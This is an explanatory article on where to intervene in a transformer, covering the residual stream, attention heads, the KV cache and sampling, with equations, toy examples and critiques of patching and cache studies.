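# Where to intervene in a transformer: residual stream, model components, attention cache or sampling step

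## How a transformer produces text and what a causal intervention on it is

A large language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Most today are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. Engineers write the training procedure, but not the rule by which a trained model continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". That rule is somewhere in the billions of numbers that training adjusted, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find and describe it.

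Researchers can train a small classifier to decode a fact from a transformer's internal values, but the classifier may succeed even though nothing later in the computation depends on that fact. So they also intervene, by changing a value, letting the rest of the computation run, and comparing the new output with the old one. They can change the running vector that carries information from layer to layer, the parts of the model that write to that vector, the stored record of earlier tokens, or the tokens that the model outputs and then receives as input. These interventions test different things because of how the model produces text.

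### From a prompt to one new token

If we treat each word as one token, the prompt "The Colosseum is in" has four positions. The model looks up a learned vector for each token in an embedding table. This vector is the starting value of the position's residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Older models such as GPT-2 also add a vector that encodes the token's position. Most recent models instead encode position inside the attention step (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

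Each layer then makes two additions to the residual stream, first from its attention heads and then from its MLP. Write $h_t^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, so that $h_t^{0}$ is the embedding. Following the formulation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a single attention head in layer $\ell$ computes

$$q_t = W_Q h_t^{\ell-1}, \qquad k_t = W_K h_t^{\ell-1}, \qquad v_t = W_V h_t^{\ell-1}$$

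$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)} \quad (s \le t), \qquad o_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s$$

and the layer as a whole updates the residual stream by

$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t^{\ell-1} + \sum_{r=1}^{H} o_t^{(r)}, \qquad h_t^{\ell} = \tilde{h}_t + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 \tilde{h}_t + b_1) + b_2 .$$

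The vectors $q_t$, $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the query, key and value at position $t$, each with $d_{\text{head}}$ entries. $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices, and every head in every layer has its own set. $a_{t,s}$ is the attention weight that position $t$ gives to position $s$; the weights for one $t$ are positive and add up to 1. The condition $s \le t$ is the causal mask, which stops a position from attending to later ones. $W_O$ turns the weighted sum of values into a vector of the residual stream's size, and $o_t^{(r)}$ is the output of head $r$ out of $H$ heads. In the last formula, $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the MLP's learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts separately on each number, where these numbers are the MLP's neurons.

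In the example, some head at the position of "in" may have a query that matches the key of "Colosseum". If so, the head gives "Colosseum" a large weight and adds a transformed copy of that position's value to the residual stream at "in". The MLP then processes only the residual stream at "in", so attention is the only step in a layer that moves information between positions.

Both updates are additions, so the residual stream at any layer equals the embedding plus everything that heads and MLPs have added so far. This lets researchers speak of one head's contribution. The contributions are not perfectly separate, because a normalisation step, which the equations leave out, rescales the vector before a component processes it. Architectures also differ in detail. In Pythia and Falcon, two families of open models, the MLP takes as input the residual stream from before the attention update (Variengien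 and Winsor, 2025, *Look Before You Leap*).

After the last layer $L$, the model turns the residual stream at the final position $n$ into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits are $z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_n^{L})$, where $W_U$ is another learned matrix. The softmax function converts them into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The sampling step then picks one token, either at random according to $p$ or by taking the most likely one. If it picks "Rome", the program appends "Rome" to the sequence and gives it to the model as the next input, and the process repeats.

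### Prefill, decoding and the KV cache

The causal mask prevents each position from depending on later ones, so the keys and values at "Colosseum" stay the same as the text grows. The program stores them so that it does not have to run the whole sequence through the model again for every new token. This store, called the KV cache, holds the key and value of every past position for every head in every layer. It does not hold old queries, because each query is used only at its own position.

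Li, Wang and Chen (2026) describe the two resulting phases, prefill and decoding, in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*. During prefill, the model processes the prompt, many positions at a time, and fills the cache. During decoding, it processes one token per step. Each attention head uses the new token's query and the stored keys to weight the stored values, and each layer adds one entry to the cache. The model cannot compute the entries for generated tokens in advance because they depend on what it has just produced (*Building py-kvcache*, 2026).

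The size of the cache in bytes is $2 \times L \times H_{kv} \times D \times S \times b$, where the 2 counts keys and values, $L$ is the number of layers, $H_{kv}$ the number of key-value heads per layer, $D$ the size of each head's vectors, $S$ the number of positions and $b$ the bytes per number. For a model of about 70 billion parameters with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and head size 128, Li and colleagues calculate roughly 320 KiB per token, or 40 GiB for a prompt of 128,000 tokens. The cache therefore holds more than 160,000 numbers for each token. Every later position can use these numbers, and an experimenter can change any of them.

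*PrefillShare* (2026) writes a decoding step as a function of two things. In slightly simplified notation,

$$(x_{t+1}, \Delta C_t) = F(x_t, C_{t-1}), \qquad C_t = [\,C_{t-1};\ \Delta C_t\,],$$

where $x_t$ is the current input token, $C_{t-1}$ the cache from all earlier positions, $\Delta C_t$ the new keys and values, and $F$ the model together with its sampling step. The formula answers a question on which many later experiments turn: how can something that happened at an earlier position affect a later one during generation? Only two arguments go into $F$, so there are two routes. One is the stored keys and values. The other is the identity of the sampled tokens.

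Suppose the model has written "Rome" and goes on to write ", the capital of Italy". The word "Italy" may depend partly on the keys and values stored at "Colosseum". It may also depend on "Rome" being in the text, regardless of whether the model or a person wrote it. These routes mix because, once "Rome" is fed back, the model computes keys and values for it that reflect both the token and whatever the attention heads at that position read from the cache. An experimenter can separate the routes by teacher forcing, which means feeding the model a fixed sequence instead of the tokens it would sample. This closes the token route and leaves the cache route open, so sampled tokens can be mediators, quantities through which a cause has its effect. The formula does not include the residual streams of earlier positions, which the program has already discarded. This bears on whether the residual stream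 can count as the complete state of the computation.

### The computation as a causal graph

Every quantity in the equations is a function of earlier quantities, so Variengien and Winsor, like others in the field, treat the network's computational graph as a causal graph. Its nodes are internal quantities such as the residual stream at one layer and position, a head's output, a key or a logit. An arrow runs from A to B when the calculation of B uses A. Nothing in this graph is random until the sampling step, so *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a formal theory of intervention experiments, leaves probability out of its framework.

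An intervention sets a node to a value of the experimenter's choosing. It cuts the arrows that lead into the node, so the usual inputs no longer determine it, and lets everything downstream recompute. If $F$ now stands for some number read off the output, such as the logit of "Rome", the effect of changing node $o$ to the value $\tilde{o}$ is

$$\Delta F = F(\mathrm{do}(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})) - F(o).$$

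The intervention target is the node the experimenter sets. It can be coarse, such as the whole residual stream at one position, or as fine as a single neuron.

An experimenter can read and overwrite every node in a transformer exactly and rerun the same prompt without limit. Interpreting the results is harder, because a change to one component, A, normally changes everything after it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two possible cases in which changing A gives the same result. A may affect the output C only through a second component, B. Or A may affect C directly, while B, which also reads from A, only boosts or dampens the signal. To tell these cases apart, researchers use path patching, which lets the change at A reach one chosen downstream component and shields the others.

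### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching takes the new value from another run of the same model. *PatchLens* (2026) uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model continues with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with "Rome". The experimenter runs the first prompt (the donor) and saves the value of the target. The experimenter then runs the second prompt (the recipient) twice, once unchanged for comparison and once with the saved value written over the target. If "Paris" becomes more likely in the patched run, the saved value carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

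What a patch can reveal depends on the donor prompt. With the Colosseum prompt as recipient, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest the donor "The Louvre is in" for finding where the model handles the landmark, and the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" for finding where it handles the language. Patching can't detect what the two prompts have in common. For example, patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel's country and one about Joe Biden's will find parts of the model that distinguish the two people but miss any part that only registers that the answer is a country.

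The experimenter also needs a number to measure. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, which here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Probabilities distort small effects, because adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that only damages the model will lower the logit of the answer it currently favours and so move the difference in the expected direction. The two logits are therefore worth checking separately.

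To compare patches across prompts, researchers usually express the result as recovery, the share of the gap between recipient and donor that the patch closes. Barez and colleagues call it counterfactual effect recovery. With $M$ for the chosen metric,

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{recipient}}}{M_{\text{donor}} - M_{\text{recipient}}} .$$

In an invented example, the logit difference is $-4$ on the Colosseum prompt, $+4$ on the Eiffel Tower prompt, and $-1$ after patching one head. Recovery is $(-1+4)/(4+4) = 0.375$. "Rome" still has the higher logit, so accuracy would not change, even though patching the head closed more than a third of the gap. If the patched value were $+2$, recovery would be 0.75 and the answer would flip.

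Recovery can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, a patched value of $+6$ gives 1.25 and a value of $-5$ gives $-0.125$. Barez and colleagues also warn that when the two original outputs hardly differ, the denominator is close to zero and a trivial shift produces an enormous score. The formula also uses only the recipient's and donor's original answers, so it cannot identify a change to a third answer. Variengien and Winsor found such a case in Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using prompts that each contained a story and a question about it. When they replaced the residual stream at the last position in the middle layers, the model answered the donor's question from the recipient's story, as accurately as it answers questions without patching.

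Ablation replaces a component's contribution with something uninformative. The simplest replacement is zero, but zero has no special meaning inside the network, so many researchers prefer the component's average over a dataset or its value on another prompt. Using a value from another prompt is patching in the reverse direction, since it copies from a spoiled run into an intact one. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this last method over the others in most situations, because it alters only what differs between the two prompts and tends to keep the internal values closer to those the model ordinarily produces.

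Steering adds a vector to the existing value: $\hat{z} = z + \alpha v$, where $z$ is the target (often the residual stream), $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common way to compute $v$, described by Zhang and colleagues, is to average the internal values over prompts that elicit a behaviour and subtract the average over prompts that elicit its opposite. Steering is mainly a means of control, but it also serves as a causal test of whether moving along $v$ can change the behaviour. The result of that test depends on $\alpha$, and the formula does not limit $\alpha$ to the range that real prompts would produce.

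### Sufficient, necessary and backed up

If inserting a donor value into a run produces a behaviour the run lacked, that value was sufficient for the behaviour, given everything else in the run. If removing a value destroys a behaviour the run had, the value was necessary in that run. Heimersheim and Nanda show how much the results of these two tests can differ, using a toy circuit in which two components, A and B, feed a third, C.

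| Circuit | Insert A's correct value when A and B are both wrong | Spoil A when A and B are both right |
|---|---|---|
| C needs A and B | No effect | Behaviour breaks |
| C needs A or B | Behaviour restored | No effect |

In the first circuit, an experimenter who only inserts values will conclude that A does nothing. In the top row of the table, A holds exactly the relevant information, but the output doesn't change because A's partner is missing. This is an exception to the rule in *PatchLens* that an unchanged output means the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, though the rule is fair as a first approximation. In the second circuit, an experimenter who only removes values will overlook A.

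A second circuit of this kind exists in GPT-2 small. The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary", and certain attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the end. When researchers ablate one of them, other heads that had contributed little start copying the name. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which these backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. If a head normally adds 2 to the logit difference, ablating it would then lower the difference by only 0.6, and a reader of that result would estimate the head's contribution at less than a third of its actual value. Ablating the head together with its backups gives a better estimate, but researchers must know which heads are the backups.

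Sufficiency tests can also mislead, because a component in layer 10 of the donor run has already received the results of layers 1 to 9. Inserting its value can therefore restore a behaviour on its own even when most of the computation happened earlier. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that insertion finds a cross-section of the mechanism, a set of places through which everything relevant passes, rather than the whole mechanism. Barez and colleagues apply a stricter test to whole circuits. They keep only the circuit's own values, replace everything outside it with reference values, and measure how much of the behaviour survives. According to them, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

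Both toy circuits are cases of interaction, where the effect of one component depends on the state of another. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) examines what this means for the usual practice of patching one place at a time. If a patch to one head moves the logit difference by 0.5, one-at-a-time patching generally cannot show whether it would still do so after a change to a head further upstream, because it never produces a state in which the upstream head has changed and the experimenter also sets the downstream head. Kadu and colleagues ran the missing combinations for two connected groups of heads in GPT-2 small, on the John and Mary task. Changing the upstream group altered the downstream group's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, so the single measurements did carry over on this well-studied circuit.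 Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory, and it concerns one connection in a small model, so it gives little reason to assume the same elsewhere.

### What a changed output leaves open

All these methods assume that the altered computation still resembles what the model does without intervention. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this assumption fails. Suppose all natural values of a two-number vector lie in a circle of radius $r$, with one at $(r, 0)$ from the centre and another at $(0, r)$. Patching the first number of the first vector into the second gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and therefore outside the circle, so no prompt would produce it. Replacing the whole vector avoids this problem, but combines the donor's vector with recipient values that it never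 occurred with before.

Such departures are often harmless, because later layers ignore the unusual part. They are worrying when the strange value activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, and that pathway happens to produce the answer the researcher predicted. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, deliberately created this situation by planting hidden pathways in four models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every prompt in their tests. They then ran standard interventions. The worst affected was distributed alignment search, a method trained to find directions that produce the predicted answer when swapped between two prompts. On a task about "he" and "she", when the method was trained with the more visible kinds of planted pathway present, between 81% and 100% of its successes ran mainly through them. Measuring how far the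 altered vector lay from its natural neighbours did worse than chance at identifying the bad cases on that task.

It is less clear how often this happens in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later neurons being outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B the share reached about 30% on a grammar task, but only when they barred the search from using the directions that carry the genuine signal. Their check can also miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its usual range but the combination is unusual. These results are fairly reassuring about ordinary patching, though a method's success is weaker evidence the more freely the method can search for an effect.

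If changing a quantity changes the output, then that quantity, set to that value on those prompts, can affect the behaviour. Showing that the model normally produces the behaviour through that quantity takes more evidence. How much more depends on the target, because a residual stream, a head, a set of cached keys and values, and a sampled token differ in what they contain, how long a change to them lasts and how natural the altered state is. The choice of target therefore depends on the claim being tested.

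## Whether the residual stream contains the whole state of the computation

An experimenter could move a model's complete state from one run to another by patching a single quantity, if that quantity held everything the rest of the computation depends on. The residual stream is the obvious candidate, because the model calculates every key, value, head output and MLP output from it. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that it is the complete state and that the KV cache is redundant. They are right about the next token if the state includes the residual vectors at all positions. Their claim doesn't hold for later tokens once someone has patched the model, and most patching experiments change only one position rather than all of them.

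### The residual Markov property and its proof

A process has the Markov property when its future depends on its past only through its present state. Qasim and colleagues define a version of this for transformers. The residual Markov property holds at layer $\ell$ if the residual vectors of all positions at that layer determine the next-token distribution, however the model arrived at them:

$$p(x_{t+1}) = G_\ell\left(h_1^{\ell}, h_2^{\ell}, \dots, h_t^{\ell}\right),$$

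where $G_\ell$ is a fixed function.

The proof follows the computation upwards. With the normalisation step included, the keys and values of the next layer are

$$k_s^{\ell+1} = R_s\, W_K\, \mathrm{norm}(h_s^{\ell}), \qquad v_s^{\ell+1} = W_V\, \mathrm{norm}(h_s^{\ell}).$$

The rotation $R_s$, which encodes position, depends only on the position number $s$, and the weight matrices are fixed after training. The residual vectors at layer $\ell$ therefore determine all the queries, keys and values of layer $\ell+1$. From these we get the attention weights, the head outputs, the MLP outputs and then the residual vectors at layer $\ell+1$. We repeat this step, with no other input, until the last layer, where the vector at the final position gives the logits.

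The property holds at every layer from 0 to $L$. At layer 0, the residual vectors are just embeddings, so the property means only that the text so far determines the next-token distribution.

Qasim and colleagues conclude that, given these vectors, the cache carries zero additional information about the next token. That is correct, but the same holds for every head and MLP above layer $\ell$, since their outputs are also functions of these vectors. Every mediator in a deterministic network is a function of its causes but still mediates their effects. The model needs the keys and values to move information from "Colosseum" to a later position. Once an experimenter overwrites a key, that key no longer depends on the residual stream. So the cache is not redundant as an intervention target, even though it is redundant in an unmodified model.

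### Tests on six models

Qasim and colleagues tested six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They saved the residual vectors entering each layer, recalculated the keys and values from them and compared the results with the cache. The two matched exactly in every layer with ordinary attention.

The exception was Gemma 3-4B, in which 29 of the 34 layers use sliding-window attention, so a position in those layers can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. The values in those layers matched exactly, but the keys did not. Qasim and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the rotation, because these layers count positions from the start of the window, while the reconstruction counted from the start of the text. If so, the residual vector contains all the information about the token's content, and the reconstruction needs only the right position number.

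They then generated 30 tokens from one prompt, a request to explain why the sky is blue, once with the cache and once by running the whole text through the model again at every step. They always took the most likely token. All six models, Gemma included, produced the same 30 tokens both ways, and generating without the cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. On 500 questions from HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings, recalculating the keys and values layer by layer gave the same predictions as the cache in the five models without sliding windows. In Gemma, the same recalculation reduced accuracy from 49.2% to 25.0%, about chance level, because it left out both the window positions and the limit on how far back a token may attend.

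The third test was a patching experiment. The donor prompt was "What is the capital of Australia?" and the recipient prompt "What language is spoken in France?". At each layer in turn, Qasim and colleagues replaced the recipient's residual stream with the donor's and let the model continue. They measured the result with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

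which is zero only when the distributions $p$ and $q$ are identical. In SmolLM2-135M, which has 30 layers, and in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 24, the divergence between the patched run and the donor run was zero at every layer. The patched model answered "Canberra" wherever they inserted the donor's values.

This zero follows by construction. Once the donor's vectors have replaced the recipient's at every position, the remaining layers apply the same weights to the same numbers as in the donor run, so the two runs are identical from that point on. An untrained network with random weights would pass this test, and so would any other network built in layers. Qasim and colleagues nearly make this point when they remark that the result is exact because the same weights process the continuation. The experiment confirms that the patching code works, but it can't show how a trained model distributes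 information over positions or layers, because any distribution would give the same result.

### A toy model of a partly patched state

The definition covers only one token, $x_{t+1}$. To produce the token after it, the model reads the keys and values of all earlier positions at every layer. The residual vectors at layer $\ell$ determine the keys and values in layers $\ell+1$ and above. But the model computed the keys and values in layers 1 to $\ell$ from residual vectors in lower layers before the patch, so the patch does not change them.

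Two tokens and two layers are enough to show the consequence. Let the residual stream be a single number, with one attention head per layer and no MLP or normalisation. All keys are equal, so each position gives equal weight to itself and to every earlier position, and the value is simply the residual stream. Each layer then adds the average of everything so far:

$$h_t^{\ell} = h_t^{\ell-1} + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s \le t} h_s^{\ell-1}.$$

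Token A has embedding 0 and token B has embedding 9. The recipient prompt is "A A", the donor prompt is "B B", and the output is $h_t^{2}$. After the prompt, the experimenter feeds A as the third token in every run. This is teacher forcing, and it prevents the patch from having any effect by changing the text.

| Run | Cached values, layer 1 | Cached values, layer 2 | Output at position 2 | Output at position 3 |
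|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Donor | 9, 9 | 18, 18 | 36 | 20 |
| Both positions patched after layer 1 | 0, 0 | 18, 18 | 36 | 12 |
| Position 2 patched after layer 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 18 | 27 | 6 |
| Both positions patched after layer 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 36 | 0 |

Patching both positions after layer 1 reproduces the donor's output exactly at position 2, as the Markov property requires, but not at position 3. In the donor run, layer 1 attention at the third token averages 9, 9 and 0, which gives $(9+9+0)/3 = 6$, and the final output is $6 + (18+18+6)/3 = 20$. In the patched run, layer 1 attention averages the recipient's zeros instead, and the final output is $0 + (18+18+0)/3 = 12$. Recovery falls from 1 to 0.6. The patched cache combines a first layer from "A A" with a second layer from "B B", a pair that no prompt would produce.

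The last row shows the extreme case, where a patch after the final layer gives a perfect match on the next token but leaves the whole cache unchanged, so the patch can affect later tokens only through the token the model samples. In the experiment with the two capital-and-language prompts, a model patched at the top layer would produce "Canberra" and then continue with a cache computed entirely from the prompt about France. In a model with 34 layers, patching all positions after layer 20 means later tokens still attend to the recipient's keys and values in the first 20 layers. Only a patch at layer 0 transfers everything, and that is the same as changing the prompt.

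Patching only one position leaves more of the recipient in place. In the fourth row, the output at position 2 is 27, compared with the donor's 36, because layer 2 still averages in the recipient's value from position 1. In the same way, Pythia could answer the donor's question from the recipient's story in Variengien and Winsor's experiment because the story remained available in the keys and values of the earlier positions.

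What counts as the whole state therefore depends on how far ahead we want to predict. For one token, the residual vectors of all positions at any one layer are enough. For a longer continuation, we need the keys and values of all positions at all layers, or the residual vectors from which the model can recalculate them. If nobody has intervened in the run, the text is also enough, because the model can recompute everything else from it. After an intervention it isn't, because running the text through the model again would not reproduce the change. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) relied on the cache to preserve such a change. They steered a model only while it wrote the first part of its cache, and its later answers changed.

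### Whether one stored vector per token is enough

Qasim and colleagues also propose KV-Direct, which saves memory by storing only the residual vector for older tokens and recalculating their keys and values when needed. For Gemma 3-4B, they report that one residual vector takes 5 KB per token, compared with 136 KB for the keys and values of all 34 layers. They say that this one vector is enough for every layer.

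A residual vector stored at one layer does not give a program the keys and values of every layer unless the program also reruns the model. The keys and values of layer $\ell+1$ come from the residual vector after layer $\ell$, and this vector is different at each layer. A program can compute the keys and values of layer 11 from a vector stored after layer 10 with two matrix multiplications. For those of layer 12, it must first run layer 11, including its attention step, which also needs the vectors of all earlier positions. The keys and values of layers 1 to 10 came from earlier residual vectors, and the model has no operation for recovering those from the stored one. Storing the embedding from layer 0 gives access to the keys and values of every layer, but only through a full forward pass, and then the program might as well store the token's number in the vocabulary, which takes a few bytes.

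The alternative is to store one residual vector per layer. For Gemma, this would take $34 \times 5 = 170$ KB per token, more than the cache it would replace. By the same calculation, the residual vectors would take more space than the cache in five of the six models. The exception is Qwen3-0.6B, where the saving would be a factor of 2 rather than the reported 56.

The description of KV-Direct is inconsistent on this point. The pseudocode stores a residual vector at every layer, while the memory formula counts one per token, and Qasim and colleagues write that the prototype uses full recomputation. Full recomputation explains why the prototype's output matched the cached output, so the match is no evidence for the lower-memory scheme. For interpretability, the singular "the residual stream" is misleading because each position has a different vector at each layer, and patching one does not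 set the others.

### Rounding and the difference between cached and uncached runs

Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, report an apparently opposite result. They ran LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-2B in half precision (16 bits per number) on 700 school mathematics problems, with and without the cache, using three ways of choosing tokens and five random seeds. In all 31,500 pairs, the two runs produced different text within 128 tokens, even when the program always chose the most likely token.

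Rounding can cause this because the result of a sum in half precision depends on the order of the additions. Between 2,048 and 4,096 the format can represent only even whole numbers, so

$$(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048, \qquad 2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050.$$

The program calculates one new position at a time with a cache, and all positions together without one. The software may use a different routine in each case, adding the same products in a different order, which makes the keys and values differ slightly. The cache preserves these differences, so they affect the calculation of every later token. The effect is usually invisible, but if two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the two runs then continue different texts.

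Chodavarapu and Xu tested this explanation by repeating the comparison with 32 bits per number, on 600 problems per model. No token changed, and the average KL divergence was about $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$, compared with 0.11 to 0.12 in half precision. This is good evidence that rounding caused the half-precision differences.

Their larger figures are harder to attribute to rounding. In the main experiment, the average KL divergence was between 10.7 and 12.8, roughly a hundred times the half-precision figure in the control. Part of the gap probably arises because the main experiment keeps comparing predictions after the runs have written different tokens, when the predictions are about different texts. At the second decoding step, the vectors of the cached and uncached Mistral runs were almost perpendicular at the first layer measured, with a cosine similarity of 0.015. Different input tokens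 could cause this, but a rounding error of 0.036%, which Chodavarapu and Xu measured for a single sum of products, hardly could. They also find that the runs usually first differ at the first generated token, although their states are identical after prefill. Rounding would produce this pattern only if most answers started with a near-tie. Some other difference between the two programs may have contributed. The 32-bit control can't rule this out if it measured something different from the main experiment, as its much smaller half-precision figures suggest.

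Chodavarapu and Xu also ran a patching experiment on the 600 problems per model with the highest divergence. They copied the residual stream of the cached run into the uncached run at the first decoding step, either at one layer or at all layers at once, and measured how much of the divergence disappeared over up to 32 steps. The median recovery for single layers was about zero. With all layers patched, the average recovery was between −2.6% and −5.3%, meaning the patch slightly increased the divergence. They conclude that the divergence is in the KV cache and that interventions on the residual stream cannot reach it.

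The patch would probably have failed wherever the divergence was located. An uncached run recalculates every position from the text at each step, so the patch is gone by the second step. It could affect later steps only by changing the token chosen at the first step. In the toy model, an uncached loop would give 0 at position 3 after any one-time patch, whereas the cached loop gave 12. If Chodavarapu and Xu had instead patched into the cached run, the arithmetic at the following steps would still have produced new rounding differences. They acknowledge that they reached their conclusion by elimination and call direct patching of the cached keys and values the most important next experiment.

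The two studies therefore do not conflict about the architecture. Qasim and colleagues state that their proof assumes both calculations perform the same operations in the same order. In each of Chodavarapu and Xu's runs, every key still comes from that run's own residual vector, but runs with different rounding have slightly different residual vectors and so slightly different caches. Their results differ on how often this matters in practice. Qasim and colleagues used bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer significant digits than the one Chodavarapu and Xu used, and still got identical tokens, on different hardware and software. Besides the 30-token test, they compared KV-Direct with the ordinary cache over 50 tokens for each of five prompts, and in a separate test over 250 tokens. They used two small models each time, and every token matched. In the five-prompt comparison, the KL divergence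 was below $10^{-5}$, about what small rounding differences would leave.

In patching experiments, it is safer to generate the baseline and patched outputs the same way, either both with a cache or both without. Otherwise, a small measured effect may come from numerical differences between cached and uncached computation, and a patch applied only once may persist in the cached run but disappear in the uncached one.

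### Keys and values as a second channel

A different view treats the cache as a separate channel for information. The residual stream carries information vertically, from layer to layer at one position, and the keys and values carry it horizontally, from earlier positions to later ones within a layer. The writer known as janus proposed this view in a September 2025 post on X, which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite as *How information flows through transformers*. The research group Anima Labs hosts a copy of the text.

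This agrees with the proof above. Qasim and colleagues show that all the information in the cache comes from the residual stream. The horizontal channel is the only connection between positions in a forward pass, but it can carry information without creating it. vgel, Vaněk and colleagues make both points in a post about the *Latent Introspection* experiments. They describe keys and values as a persistent hidden state within a conversation, and add that a provider can recalculate them instead of storing them and get the same next token.

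The post by janus also counts the routes that information can take. Suppose it starts in the keys and values of one layer and position, and has to reach the attention step $n$ layers higher and $m$ positions later. It must move up $n$ times and right $m$ times, in any order, so the number of routes is

$$\binom{m+n}{n} = \frac{(m+n)!}{m!\,n!}.$$

Information that moves up one layer and across two positions can take three routes. It can move up before crossing either position, after crossing one, or after crossing both. For ten layers and ten positions, there are 184,756 routes.

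The formula is correct if it counts sequences of positions, one for each of the $n$ layers, where each position is the same as the previous one or later. At each layer, the position reads the information and adds it to its residual stream. The formula leaves out one complication that janus mentions, that information can move up at a single position either through the attention and MLP steps or by staying in the residual stream.

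The formula counts all the routes that the wiring permits, but most of them may have attention weights so small that they carry almost no information. The routes also share the same vectors, so adding routes does not add capacity. It does not make the computation deeper either, because each route goes through each layer at most once. A longer text provides more routes but no more sequential steps until the model samples a token and starts again at the first layer. The post claims that the architecture allows a model to draw on what it computed at earlier positions, which the equations support, and treats how models use these routes as a separate question.

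They give less support to its suggestion that the values could make almost all of a layer's residual stream available to later positions. That was plausible for older designs, in which the values of all heads together were as large as the residual stream, but many recent models share keys and values between heads to save memory. According to the dimensions that Qasim and colleagues list, a layer of Gemma 3-4B stores 1,024 numbers as values for a residual vector of 2,560. A layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B stores 128 for a vector of 896. One layer's values in these models must therefore leave out part of the residual stream, though another layer's may include it.

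The channel also limits interventions because, in the equations, layer $\ell$ reads only the keys and values of layer $\ell$. The essay *information flow in transformers*, by nostalgebraist, compares a transformer to a program that stores its state in ordered blocks of memory, where each part of the program can use that state only in limited ways. If the model first computes something in layer 20 at an earlier position, a later position can read it only from layer 21 upwards, unless the model has also written it into the text. A patch to the residual stream after layer 20 has the same limit, and its effect depends on whether the layers above still read what it changed.

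## Changing the residual stream at one layer and position

Researchers usually patch the residual stream at every layer and position, one at a time, to map where a piece of information is at each stage of the computation. They can also patch only one direction within the vector. This supports a more specific claim about how the model represents the information, but the claim is more likely to be wrong, because a search over directions can find one that produces the right answer through a mechanism the model never uses without the patch.

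### The map for the sentence about John and Mary

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* demonstrates the procedure on GPT-2 small. The donor prompt, which he calls the clean prompt, is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The recipient, or corrupted, prompt differs only in the subject of the second clause, which is "Mary" instead of "John", so the right continuation is "John". The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which is positive for the donor and negative for the recipient.

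In each patched run, the experimenter overwrites the recipient's vector with the donor's at one position and at the start of one layer, then records the logit difference. If each word and the comma count as one token, the prompt has 14 positions. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, usually numbered 0 to 11, so the full map takes $12 \times 14 = 168$ patched runs.

Much of the map follows from the set-up. The first nine tokens are the same in both prompts, so under the causal mask a patch there replaces a vector with an identical one. Patching the second subject at the start of layer 0 amounts to changing the word, so recovery is 1. Recovery is also 1 at the final position after the last layer, because only that position feeds into the prediction. Only the experiment shows how the information moves between these two positions. The effect stays at the second subject through the early layers, then moves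 to the final position in layers 7 and 8 without passing through "gave", "the" or "bag".

Intermediate values on the map are easy to misread. The logit difference in this design runs from $-x$ to $x$, so a patch that destroys the model's preference between the two names scores a recovery of 0.5. Nanda points out that setting all the logits to zero would give the same score. GPT-2 small also favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit regardless of the sentence, a third of the typical difference of 3. Running each pair in both directions and averaging the results cancels this bias.

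### What the copied vector includes

Patching a residual vector locates the information about the second subject, but does not identify which component computed it, because the vector combines the contributions of all earlier layers. It also does not identify which later component uses the information. Nanda describes two mechanisms that would give the same map. In the mechanism researchers found in GPT-2 small, some heads detect at the second subject that the name is a repeat, and heads in layers 7 and 8 carry this result to the final position. Alternatively, the heads in layers 7 and 8 could carry only the name "John", and later layers could rule out any earlier name that matches it. Researchers can distinguish these mechanisms by patching individual heads or the paths between them.

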